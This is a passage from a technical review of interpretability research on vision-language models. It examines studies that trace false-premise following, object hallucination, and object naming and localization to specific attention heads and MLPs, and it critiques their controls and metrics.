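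The models seem to represent the contradiction internally even when they give the wrong answer. Hua and colleagues trained probes that recovered both the picture's subject and the caption's from the same internal vectors. Another probe detected whether the two agreed, with accuracy approaching 100% in the final layers. In *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) also found that a conflict signal could be decoded from the middle layers of LLaVA-OneVision.

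To find heads that influence the choice, Hua and colleagues multiplied each head's output at the last position of the prompt by factors from −10 to 10. They describe three kinds of head in Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the model's accuracy when they amplified one example of each kind tenfold:

| Amplified head | Asked about image, Pascal VOC | Asked about image, CIFAR-10 | Asked about caption, Pascal VOC | Asked about caption, CIFAR-10 |
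|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.7% | 34.5% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| router head (layer 11, head 14) | 95.2% | 44.5% | 92.3% | 98.1% |
| image promotion head (layer 19, head 26) | 96.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 90.5% |
| caption promotion head (layer 13, head 26) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% |

The two promotion heads favour one source whatever the question. The router head helps with both questions on Pascal VOC, so it apparently responds to which source the user asked for. These results come from amplifying the heads to ten times their normal strength, and their effect in an ordinary run may be very different. Even with the best head amplified, Qwen2.5-VL got more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong.

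### Heads that repeat a false count

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tests the effect of removing attention heads instead of amplifying them, in counting experiments where the prompt overstates the number of objects. The researchers mean-ablated one head at a time, replacing its output at every position with its average over the positions of that prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the false count to the true one, then ablated the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in LLaVA-OneVision and in Janus-Pro. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

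| Model | False count repeated, before | After ablating random heads | After ablating selected heads | True count given, before | After ablating selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The reduction of "at least 40%" in the abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, the ablation removed 84 to 97% of the repeated counts. Accuracy on the plain question "How many are there?" changed by about one point in two models and rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision.

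In Qwen2-VL, ablating the top three heads corrected 67% of the false counts, but ablating the top ten corrected only 3%, probably because the larger ablation damaged the model's ability to write a sensible answer.

The same heads, found with counting, also affected answers about colour. The researchers ablated them and asked the models to describe objects whose colour the prompt misstated. The share of answers that followed the false premise fell from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. Some of that drop comes from answers that name no colour. After the ablation, LLaVA-OneVision named the true colour in 79% of its answers and no colour in 16%.

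#### Why the language model is the likely source

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share only their language model, Qwen2, yet five of their ten highest-ranked heads have the same layer and head numbers, including the top two, heads 3 and 6 of layer 0. Head numbers are arbitrary, so if each model had developed these heads separately while learning to use images, the numbers would match only by chance. The simplest explanation is that Qwen2 already had these heads before it was trained on images.

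Chance probably doesn't explain the overlap. Each model has 784 heads, and two random sets of ten would share 0.13 heads on average. Layer 0 is overrepresented in both lists, which makes matches more likely, but not by enough to explain the overlap. Seven of the layer's 28 heads are in one list and five are in the other, so chance would produce 1.25 matches on average, but there are four.

Text-only models also have heads that carry a user's claims. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a group of heads that carry the user's opinion several layers before another group retrieves the answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Ablating the shared heads in Qwen2 itself, with a written description in place of the picture, would be a more direct test for VLMs.

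The function of these heads is less clear than their origin. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends almost entirely to nearby text, while the top head in Janus-Pro attends mostly to image tokens. Heads in layer 0 also process the input before any other layer does, so ablating them could prevent the model from properly processing the "4" in the prompt. The model would then have no false number to repeat, and the heads would be helping it process numbers rather than choose between the prompt and the image.

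The study's check on copying doesn't settle this. After the ablation, the models still repeated a given sentence 96 to 100% of the time when the object it named was in the picture, but the sentence contained no number. A better check would be to state the correct count in the prompt and ask the models for the number.

### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Ranking attention heads by how many errors their removal corrects can't find heads that counteract those errors. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for heads that promote errors and heads that counteract them in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of questions from a dataset that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*. The two questions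 in a pair are about the same picture, but only one presupposes something that contradicts it.

Jiang and colleagues copied one head's activation at a time from the run with the clean question into the run with the misleading one. The head's score is the average drop in the logit difference (the false answer's logit minus the true answer's) over 256 examples. For example, an average drop from 1.0 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.4. Heads with positive scores are called driving heads, and those with negative scores are called resisting heads.

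The paper calls this path patching, but the procedure it describes is ordinary activation patching, because everything downstream can respond to the replaced activation. The procedure therefore doesn't show which later parts use a head's output. It can also miss heads that read the picture the same way under both questions.

Jiang and colleagues report two asymmetries. The first is that the driving scores, summed over all heads, were on average 1.51 times the resisting scores. This is roughly what one should expect whenever a false premise misleads the model. The gap between the two runs is then positive, and if head effects simply added up, their total would be the heads' share of that gap.

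The second, more informative asymmetry is that resistance to the false premise depends on fewer heads. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the total resisting effect, while the five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the total driving effect. The total driving effect was larger, but the top five resisting heads still had roughly 1.3 times the combined effect of the top five driving heads.

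Zero ablation on 500 new examples supported the labels. Removing the driving heads reduced the share of answers that followed the false premise, removing the resisting heads increased it, and removing equal numbers of both gave results in between. Removing random heads had little effect, but Jiang and colleagues drew them from the whole network, while the driving heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. Random heads matched by layer would have been a stricter control. When Kadir and Sonntag steered such matched heads on a set of pointing tasks, they got 73% of the effect of steering the discovered heads.

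The driving heads are also later in the network than the heads that make a model repeat false counts. The two groups could be part of one process, in which the earlier heads encode the claim and the later ones pass it to the answer, like the two groups in the text-only models. The difference in depth could also come from differences in the interventions, since the counting study ablated heads at every position.

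#### Intervening only when there is a conflict

Always removing the driving heads could harm answers to honest questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the resisting heads' activations to detect a false premise, and removed the driving heads only when the probe reported one. A language model judged the answers, and a second one repeated the judging. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on the clean questions according to each judge:

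| Model | False premise followed, before | Driving heads always removed | Removed only on detected conflict | Accuracy change, first judge | Accuracy change, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | −4.7 | −3.3 |
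| LLaVA 7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | −6.5 | −1.5 |

The conditional version keeps most of the benefit, but its effect on accuracy is less clear because the judges disagree about which models lose accuracy. The benefit is also small in the two Qwen models, which still give most of their premise-driven answers. The method does seem to work beyond the object questions used to find the heads. Removing the same heads reduced errors about attributes and relations by 3 to 32 points and also helped on a second benchmark.

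### Reporting an object that isn't there

Heads that repeat false premises may contribute little to errors about absent objects. Ablating the false-count heads changed accuracy on POPE by at most one point in all three models. POPE questions are only about whether an object is present, so they contain no false claim to copy.

Liu and colleagues looked for the parts that cause these errors in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split, in which the absent objects are ones that often occur with the objects in the picture. After adding noise to the image tokens, they restored one attention block or one MLP at a time. They then compared the effect on questions where the model had correctly denied an absent object with the effect on questions where it had wrongly said "yes".

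A part entered the circuit if the difference between the groups was significant after correction for multiple tests and exceeded 0.3 standard deviations. Parts with a larger effect on correct answers form the "visual grounding pathway", and parts with a larger effect on errors form the "hallucination pathway".

The circuits contain 26 to 48 blocks per model, and each model has only two blocks per layer. The circuit includes 36% of all blocks in Qwen3-VL and 75% in LLaVA-v1.6. As in any search that uses noise, some of the effects may come from the unfamiliar state the noise creates.

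#### Redundancy or cancellation?

Liu and colleagues next restored all the parts of a pathway at once. They divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects:

$$r = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}(\text{all parts together})|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{IE}(c_i)|}$$

This ratio was between 0.07 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.32, and they conclude that the parts carry overlapping information.

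The ratio can also be low because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose three parts have effects of +1, +1 and −1 that add up. The effects sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 3, so the ratio is 0.33, although no part duplicates another. Mixed signs were common in the data. On correct answers, 61 to 83% of the effects in the grounding pathway were positive, compared with 25 to 43% in the hallucination pathway. Some redundancy is likely, especially in the grounding pathway of Qwen3-VL, where most effects had the same sign, but the ratio alone can't separate it from cancellation.

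#### The polarity flip

Liu and colleagues found that, in all five models, restoring a part of the grounding pathway pushed the model towards the right answer on average when it had answered correctly, but towards the wrong one when it had hallucinated. They infer that during an error the grounding parts themselves have come to represent the answer favoured by the language prior, and that the visual evidence isn't missing.

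The design could produce this flip even if the parts did exactly the same thing in both cases. A hallucinated answer is one where the clean run already favours the wrong word. Restoring part of that run will tend to move the model towards the wrong word too. In this invented example, a part always carries over 30% of the difference between the noisy run and the clean one:

| Answer in the clean run | Clean logit difference, right minus wrong | Noisy | After restoring the part | Effect | Restoration score |
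|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | +3.0 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.3 |
| hallucinated | −2.0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The effect changes sign but the restoration score doesn't. The hallucination pathway showed no consistent sign change, so the two groups of parts differ. But this is partly because parts were assigned to pathways by whether their effects were larger on correct answers or on errors.

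A check with the logit lens has the same weakness. The layers' contributions must sum to a final score that favours the wrong answer, so some layers must favour it. Copying the grounding parts' activations from a picture that contains the object would be more informative. If those parts still carried visual evidence, the model should become more confident that the object is there.

### Fewer hallucinations, or fewer claims?

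Liu and colleagues tested the hallucination pathway by multiplying the outputs of its parts by 0.25 or 0.5. They chose the settings on 100 questions and tested them on 400 others. In LLaVA-v1.6, suppressing all 30 parts lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they suppressed only the 10 strongest.

The false "yes" rate fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. That looks like a large gain at almost no cost, but the two figures together imply a third. POPE asks equally often about present and absent objects. If the rate of false "yes" answers falls and accuracy stays the same, the model must be denying more objects that are there. The last column below is calculated from the published figures on the assumption that the test questions were evenly split:

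| Model | False "yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | Implied correct "yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 91.5% → 84.6% |

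In Llama-3.2-Vision, the model with the 76% reduction, false reports fell by 14 points but missed objects rose by about 14 points, so much of the effect may be a general shift towards "no". Scaling random parts didn't reduce hallucination in the three models tested, so the choice of parts matters. A useful comparison would be to add a constant to the score for "no" until the false "yes" rate fell by the same amount. If accuracy fell no more than it did when scaling the circuit, the circuit would offer no advantage as a way of reducing hallucination.

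The suppression carried over unevenly to AMBER, a benchmark with other kinds of yes/no question. It reduced errors about relations by 36 to 47% in three models, but errors about attributes clearly fell in only two. Since "no" was the right answer to every AMBER question used, a shift towards "no" would reduce errors there too. The weak results on attributes suggest that any such shift varies with the kind of question.

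#### The same trade-off in captions

A model can avoid hallucinating in a caption by mentioning less. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) measured this directly in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, ablated the candidates one by one, and kept the 32 that most affected the probability of those words.

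They fine-tuned only these heads, using a small set of added weights, and lowered the scores of object words whenever the heads attended weakly to the image. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 37% to 23%. On a separate set of 200 pictures, 10% of captions mentioned an absent object after fine-tuning the selected heads, compared with 40% after the same training on matched random heads.

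But the captions also became half as long, falling from 61 to 30 words on average, and mentioned 70% of the objects in the picture instead of 78%. Length alone has a large effect on how often captions mention absent objects. When Sandhu and colleagues limited the original model to 64 tokens, its captions averaged 50 words and 28% contained an absent object. With a limit of 128 tokens, they averaged 84 words and 51% did. Under the longer limit, the modified model's captions averaged 44 words and 21.5% contained an absent object. At similar caption lengths, the modified model's rate was therefore about 6 points lower, and some of that difference may come from its captions still being slightly shorter.

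Ablation was probably important for choosing the heads, because attention to the image is an unreliable sign of hallucination. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects often receive equal attention. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), the relation between a head's image attention and hallucination reversed between yes/no questions and captions.

### Heads or MLPs?

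Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, blame the MLPs instead. They applied the logit lens before and after each attention block and each MLP in LLaVA-1.5-7B, to see how much each step favoured the right answer over the wrong one. The analysis covers 50 POPE questions, of which the model got 40 right and 10 wrong:

| Model's answer | All attention blocks | All MLPs | MLPs in layers 16 to 22 |
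|---|---|---|---|
| correct | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| wrong | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence and that these MLPs supply the language prior that overrides it. Ten wrong answers are too few for much confidence. The total contribution also has to be negative when the final answer is wrong, so the only finding is that the negative part comes from the MLPs. The measurement doesn't identify that part as a language prior, and the same MLPs supported the right answer most strongly when the model was correct.

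Liu and colleagues call this pattern, positive for correct answers and negative for errors, the polarity flip. They assign parts with a larger effect on correct answers to the grounding pathway. Their three strongest grounding parts in LLaVA-v1.6 are the MLPs of layers 17, 18 and 20, all within Guo and colleagues' range. The two studies may have found similar MLPs and given them opposite labels, although their versions of LLaVA have different language backbones, so the layers may not correspond. Across all five models, 13 of Liu and colleagues' 15 strongest grounding parts are MLPs, which is hard to reconcile with a simple division in which attention handles vision and MLPs supply the prior.

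Weakening the MLPs also gives modest results. Guo and colleagues multiplied the output of the MLP in layer 18 by 0.4. On the adversarial POPE questions, accuracy rose by 0.1 points on one set of photographs and fell by 0.4 and 0.9 points on two others. For captions, they removed a later MLP's output, and the share of captions with an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. The share fell further in InstructBLIP, from 63.4% to 49.2%, but rose from 29.2% to 31.0% in InternVL3-8B.

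These results make more sense if the parts involved strengthen whichever answer is already ahead than if they store false beliefs. Weakening them would then remove support from right and wrong answers alike. Lietzow and colleagues proposed a similar role for MLPs in conflicts with stored knowledge.

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* gives causal evidence for this view when the text conflicts with the image. Replacing MLP outputs around the layers where the model settles on an answer reversed 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-following answers and 23.4% of LLaVA-v1.6's. The MLPs pushed towards the text only when the prompt contained a conflicting claim. We would expect this if attention heads bring the false premise to the answer position and MLPs then strengthen it. Path patching from the driving heads to these MLPs could test this.

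## Is grounding a separate module?

Many of these experiments end with a short list of attention heads, such as heads that fetch information from the image, bring in stored knowledge or repeat a false count. It is tempting to conclude that a VLM contains a grounding module, which researchers could inspect or repair without touching the rest of the model. But "modular" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence:

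- Sparsity: only a few parts matter for grounding.
- Specificity: removing those parts harms grounding and little else.
- Separability: different visual tasks, such as naming an object and locating it, use different parts.
- Generality: the same parts do the same job on new data and in new models.

A single grounding module would have to be sparse, specific and general. Separability would be evidence against a single module, because it would mean that a model has several visual modules that we collectively call "grounding".

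Sparsity is the easiest claim to support, but it doesn't imply the others. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 heads, suppose ten matter for naming the fruit in a picture, ten matter for drawing a box around it, and three belong to both groups. Each task is sparse, because it uses 1% of the heads. If the three shared heads play a minor part in locating the fruit, removing all ten naming heads might lower locating accuracy from 90% to 85%, and the tasks would be close to separate modules. If locating depends heavily on those three heads, accuracy might fall to 20%. The overlap is the same in both cases, so counting shared heads can't show whether the tasks are separate. Even having no heads in common wouldn't prove independence, because the locating heads might read what the naming heads have added to the residual stream.

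### How few heads matter?

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for attention heads tied to eight cognitive functions. Three are mainly visual: recognising basic features such as colour, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five include mathematics, inference and recalling facts. GPT-4.1 broke questions from existing benchmarks into steps and labelled each with a function, and human annotators checked the results. That left 1,409 questions with 5,744 steps. Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on each head's output to predict which function the current step required. Fewer than 7% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 90% accuracy for any of the eight functions.

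A head could pass this test merely because its output reflects that the step contains numbers, and a different threshold would give a different percentage. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports a similar figure for eight functions in spatial reasoning, with fewer than 9% of heads above an importance score of 0.001. The number of sparse heads that bring in stored knowledge also depended largely on the threshold.

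Suppressing the heads gives better evidence. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of heads for each function and, as a control, the same number of random heads. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 13% of the steps about basic visual features right with the selected heads suppressed, and 71% with random heads suppressed. In mathematics, the figures were 0% and 66%. The effect was much smaller for recognising objects and scenes in the 7-billion-parameter model (73% and 85%).

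A small share of heads can be essential to a narrow task, but those heads may not be enough to perform it. The image circuits that Nikankin and colleagues tested for faithfulness contained 15% of the model's parts, including MLP neurons, which studies of heads leave out. The heads with the strongest effects aren't always essential either, since the model could usually answer even when Kadir and Sonntag blocked their best set of heads from reading the image.

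### What else breaks?

In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests of specificity. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction to use one of them. They applied the logit lens at the instruction's tokens and ranked heads by how far each one moved the scores towards the answer from the requested source. They then zeroed the top heads' outputs at those tokens, using only examples where the model had followed the instruction. With the top 40 heads zeroed, about 5% of the total, the model followed instructions to use the text about 60 percentage points less often. Zeroing random heads had little effect.

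They also tested the model's general abilities with up to 30 heads removed, which was already enough to weaken instruction following substantially. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, MMLU consists of exam questions without images, and IFEval tests instructions about the form of the answer:

| Heads removed | TextVQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.1% | 68.3% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
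| 20 | 63.3% | 67.8% | 65.7% |
| 30 | 63.3% | 66.9% | 65.3% |

This is good evidence that the heads are specific to choosing a source, but not that they are specific to grounding as a whole. If the heads were needed to read the image, the TextVQA score should have fallen. Even choosing a source doesn't seem to depend on a single module. The heads for following the image and those for following the text were largely different, and removing only the shared ones had almost no effect.

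The best evidence on heads that read the image is still Kadir and Sonntag's comparison of a picture question with a text question. Blocking the heads they studied from the image hurt performance more on the picture question, which shows some specificity, but the difference was small and comes from one model.

The heads for the eight cognitive functions look less specific. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the heads for one early function, such as recalling facts, and had Qwen2.5-VL-3B work through a chain of steps. Only 17 to 50% of the mathematical steps that the intact model had answered correctly remained correct, depending on which of five functions they suppressed. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which later functions depend on earlier ones. But each step received the model's own earlier answers, so an early mistake could cause later errors even if the suppressed heads played no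 part in mathematics. Giving the model correct answers to the earlier steps would remove this confound.

### Naming an object and locating it

Most models can both name an object and draw a box around it. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) investigated whether the two abilities use the same mechanisms in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5. They asked each model to list the objects in a photograph and, separately, to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. Because models can guess objects from context, the researchers also painted each target object out of its photograph. They kept only the 2,248 objects that the models identified in the original photograph but not in the edited one.

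They then altered the image tokens at the input to the backbone, either replacing tokens with an average token or changing their order. The table shows the share of objects that the models named correctly and the share of accurate boxes, averaged over three standards of accuracy:

| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA 7B, boxes | LLaVA 7B, names | LLaVA 13B, boxes | LLaVA 13B, names | InternVL3.5 8B, boxes | InternVL3.5 8B, names |
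|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3% | 58.1% | 47.0% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| random tokens replaced | 35.1% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 63.9% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| object's tokens replaced | 5.9% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 31.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| object's tokens shuffled | 35.3% | 58.4% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 37.7% | 83.2% |
| all image tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 62.4% | 0.3% | 67.0% | 4.7% | 81.2% |

Naming an object and drawing a box around it both depend on the object's own tokens, which make up about a tenth of the image. Drawing the box requires knowing where those tokens are, but a model can name a banana from tokens in random order.

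In a further experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from inside an object into the area around it, so that an eye might appear below a mouth. When this added border was one or two tokens wide, the predicted boxes best matched the true box enlarged by the same number of tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this "containerization". In their account, the model treats the object's tokens as a container and draws the box around them, largely regardless of how they are arranged.

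The LLaVA results fit this account well, since shuffling the object's tokens barely changed the boxes. The paper describes the effect of shuffling as slight in general, but shuffling cut InternVL's box accuracy almost in half, so InternVL evidently relies on the arrangement inside the object too. InternVL receives each photograph both as a small overview and as detailed tiles, and it locates objects mainly from the overview. Replacing the object's tokens in the overview lowered box accuracy by 36 points, compared with 10 points for the tiles. Naming accuracy fell by 9.5 points for the overview and 6.6 for the tiles.

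#### Largely distinct heads

To find the heads behind each task, Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched one head at a time from the original photograph into the one without the object, using 50 photographs. They measured the effect with perplexity, $P$, which is higher when the correct answer is less expected:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{object removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{object removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

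This mediation fraction works like the restoration score, with perplexity in place of the logit difference.

Most heads scored near zero for both tasks. The strongest were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The top ten heads for naming and the top ten for locating shared only two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. In this search, "naming" meant answering whether a given object was in the picture, because a free list can put the objects in any order. The naming heads may therefore be closer to heads that detect an object's presence.

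Schaumlöffel and colleagues then zeroed heads in order of their scores and measured box accuracy. Zeroing the naming heads severely reduced accuracy, while zeroing low-scoring heads had little effect. They conclude that the model first identifies the object and then determines its extent.

A simpler explanation is that the two lists overlap more than the top ten suggest. The top 50 heads for each task have 15 to 20 in common, and removing the naming heads removes these too. Zeroing only the naming heads that aren't on the locating list would distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment also didn't measure naming after removing the locating heads, so naming might also depend on the locating heads.

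### Knowing where objects are and how they relate

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied much the same methods to locating two objects and judging whether one is, for example, to the left of the other, tasks that one might expect to be more closely related. They used 614 photographs of household objects and furniture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the target object's tokens lowered box accuracy from 84.5% to 19.6%, but relation accuracy only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The results for the two LLaVA models are less informative because the models scored only 24.8% and 40.2% on the relation questions before any intervention, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

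The result for Qwen shows that a model can judge a relation without being able to draw an accurate box, but the model may still need to know roughly where the objects are. The replaced tokens leave a uniform patch at the object's position, and the tokens around it may still carry traces of the object. Widening the replaced area by one token lowered accuracy on relations to 89.7%. The other object also stayed intact, and in a simple photograph its position alone may be enough to infer the relation. Replacing both objects' tokens at once would be a harder test. When Liu and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the objects' tokens at every layer, performance on both tasks dropped more than under any partial block.

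Locating and judging relations shared three of their top ten heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and two in each of the other models. The next table compares the top-50 overlaps in both studies with chance. Two random sets of 50 heads in a model with $N$ heads share $50^2/N$ heads on average:

| Tasks | Model | Heads shared among the top 50 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| naming and locating | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 20 | 2.4 |
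| naming and locating | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 15 | 1.6 |
| naming and locating | InternVL3.5 8B | 18 | 2.2 |
| locating and relations | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7 | 2.4 |
| locating and relations | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 3 | 1.6 |
| locating and relations | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3 | 3.2 |

Naming and locating share eight to ten times as many heads as expected by chance, so calling them "largely distinct" understates their overlap. Locating and relations share a few of their strongest heads but hardly any others. In Qwen2.5-VL, their top 50 heads overlap no more than random sets of heads would.

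The low overlap could mean that the tasks use different heads, or that the rankings below the first few places are mostly noise. Each ranking comes from at most 50 image pairs. Ranking the heads for the same task on two different sets of image pairs would show how much overlap to expect.

The removal test again suggests something different from the overlap. Removing the locating heads also greatly reduced accuracy on relations, though removing the relation heads reduced it more. The two tasks are therefore partly separable, as in the invented example when the shared heads matter a lot.

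Other studies also suggest that tasks share a core set of heads and that each task uses some additional ones. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) kept the picture fixed in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and varied only the instruction across four tasks. Important heads clustered in the middle layers for every task, but retrieval also relied on earlier layers, while captioning and reading text in images relied more on later ones. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing 20 heads that contributed strongly to vision lowered the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66% but left question-answering accuracy at 68%. Removing only five or ten heads had raised question-answering accuracy to 72%, so this measure may be too noisy to reveal a small loss.

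### Do the same heads work elsewhere?

The eight-function study found sparse sets of functional heads in all six models, but their effects often failed to carry over to new questions. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the heads for recognising objects and scenes and tested the models on OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. Accuracy fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the other five models it changed by at most three points, although the paper reports a significant drop across all models. On another benchmark, suppressing the mathematics heads caused a collapse in two models and an 11-point drop in a third. The remaining three had scored 20% or less before suppression, so their scores had little room to fall.

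Park and colleagues' visual retrieval heads transferred better, at least between models with the same language backbone. Transfer also seems to depend on what the pictures contain. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, scored heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B by how well a list of words could account for their output. The method works in steps:

1. Take the vectors that the model's output matrix holds for the listed words.
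2. Choose the word vector that best matches the head's outputs across many pictures.
3. Rebuild the outputs from the chosen vectors as closely as possible.
4. Repeat the search on whatever remains unexplained, typically for 50 rounds.
5. Score the head by the share of variation in its outputs that the chosen vectors explain.

For each of six image datasets, one experiment used the category names as the list and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing the top 32 heads seriously disrupted classification on every dataset, while reversing random heads from the same layers did much less damage.

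Similar datasets shared more heads. Handwritten digits and photographed house numbers had many in common, as did two collections of aerial and satellite images. Reversing the heads from one dataset also hurt performance more on similar datasets. The overlap between the two digit datasets is partly built into the method, because their categories have the same names. Reversing the digit heads also impaired recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, and this result is more convincing. These heads appear to be specific to numbers, whichever dataset they occur in.

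The same method found heads for colour words. Reversing 16 of them removed nearly all colour words from LLaVA-NeXT's captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. In one caption, a dachshund's "pink sweater" became a "sweater". These heads may form a small colour module, or they may be needed only for producing colour words. Asking the model a yes-or-no question about whether two objects have the same colour, with the heads reversed, would show whether it can still use colour without naming it.

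### Answering directly and reasoning step by step

A set of heads can also fail to generalise from one way of answering to another. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) adapted a task from developmental psychology. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name, such as a row of circles sized small, large, small and a row of triangles with the same size pattern. It then chooses which of two new pictures, A or B, should also get that name. One repeats the size pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the old objects but breaks the pattern.

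In Gemma-4-26B, Minegishi and colleagues patched each head between runs in which the two candidate pictures had swapped places. The head that most strongly favoured the shared pattern was in layer 28 of 30, and the one that most strongly favoured the familiar objects was in layer 12. They zeroed the strongest pattern heads and had the model answer either directly or after reasoning in writing. Each figure below comes from 60 answers:

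| Heads removed | Pattern chosen, direct answer | Pattern chosen, step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| strongest three | 50.0% | 100% |

Without the three heads, the model's direct answers were at chance, but its accuracy recovered fully when it reasoned first. A circuit that controls direct answers therefore doesn't necessarily control those the model reaches by reasoning. If the model first describes the pictures in words, later steps can work from the description. Most experiments on conflicts between image and prior knowledge measure a one-word answer, so they don't show whether the same heads still determine what colour the model says a banana is when it reasons first.

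The role of the three heads is less certain. The two patched runs differ in whether the pattern is in picture A or picture B, so a head that only carries the letter of the chosen answer would also get a high score. Because each example appears in both orders, the model would score exactly 50% if removing the heads made it choose the same letter every time. With the heads removed, it could still copy the letter from its own text during step-by-step reasoning.

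A second experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. On ARC-AGI-1, where the model has to produce a coloured grid instead of choosing a lettered option, removing the three heads lowered accuracy more than removing three random heads. A similar test in Gemma-4-31B, using that model's own top three heads, gave the same result. However, the random heads came from the whole network, while most of the selected heads are in late layers and may matter more for any output. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control.

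### The trouble with naming a head after one task

The task used to find an attention head can suggest the wrong name for it. Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for examining what a head does across ordinary text, and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified an "answer selection" head that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated this head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, in dialogues and sentiment labelling as well as multiple choice.

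A second head had several unrelated functions. Researchers knew it as a "line width" head because it helps calculate the length of the current line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two halves of long words and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". Individual examples had not revealed that the head responds strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones, so the description of its role with years needed correcting.

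A third head gave a clear result in a controlled test but was much harder to characterise in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples didn't involve places at all.

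One attention head can have several functions because it can write different kinds of information in independent directions of its output vector, and later parts of the model can read each one separately. The experiment that finds a head may therefore test only one of its functions.

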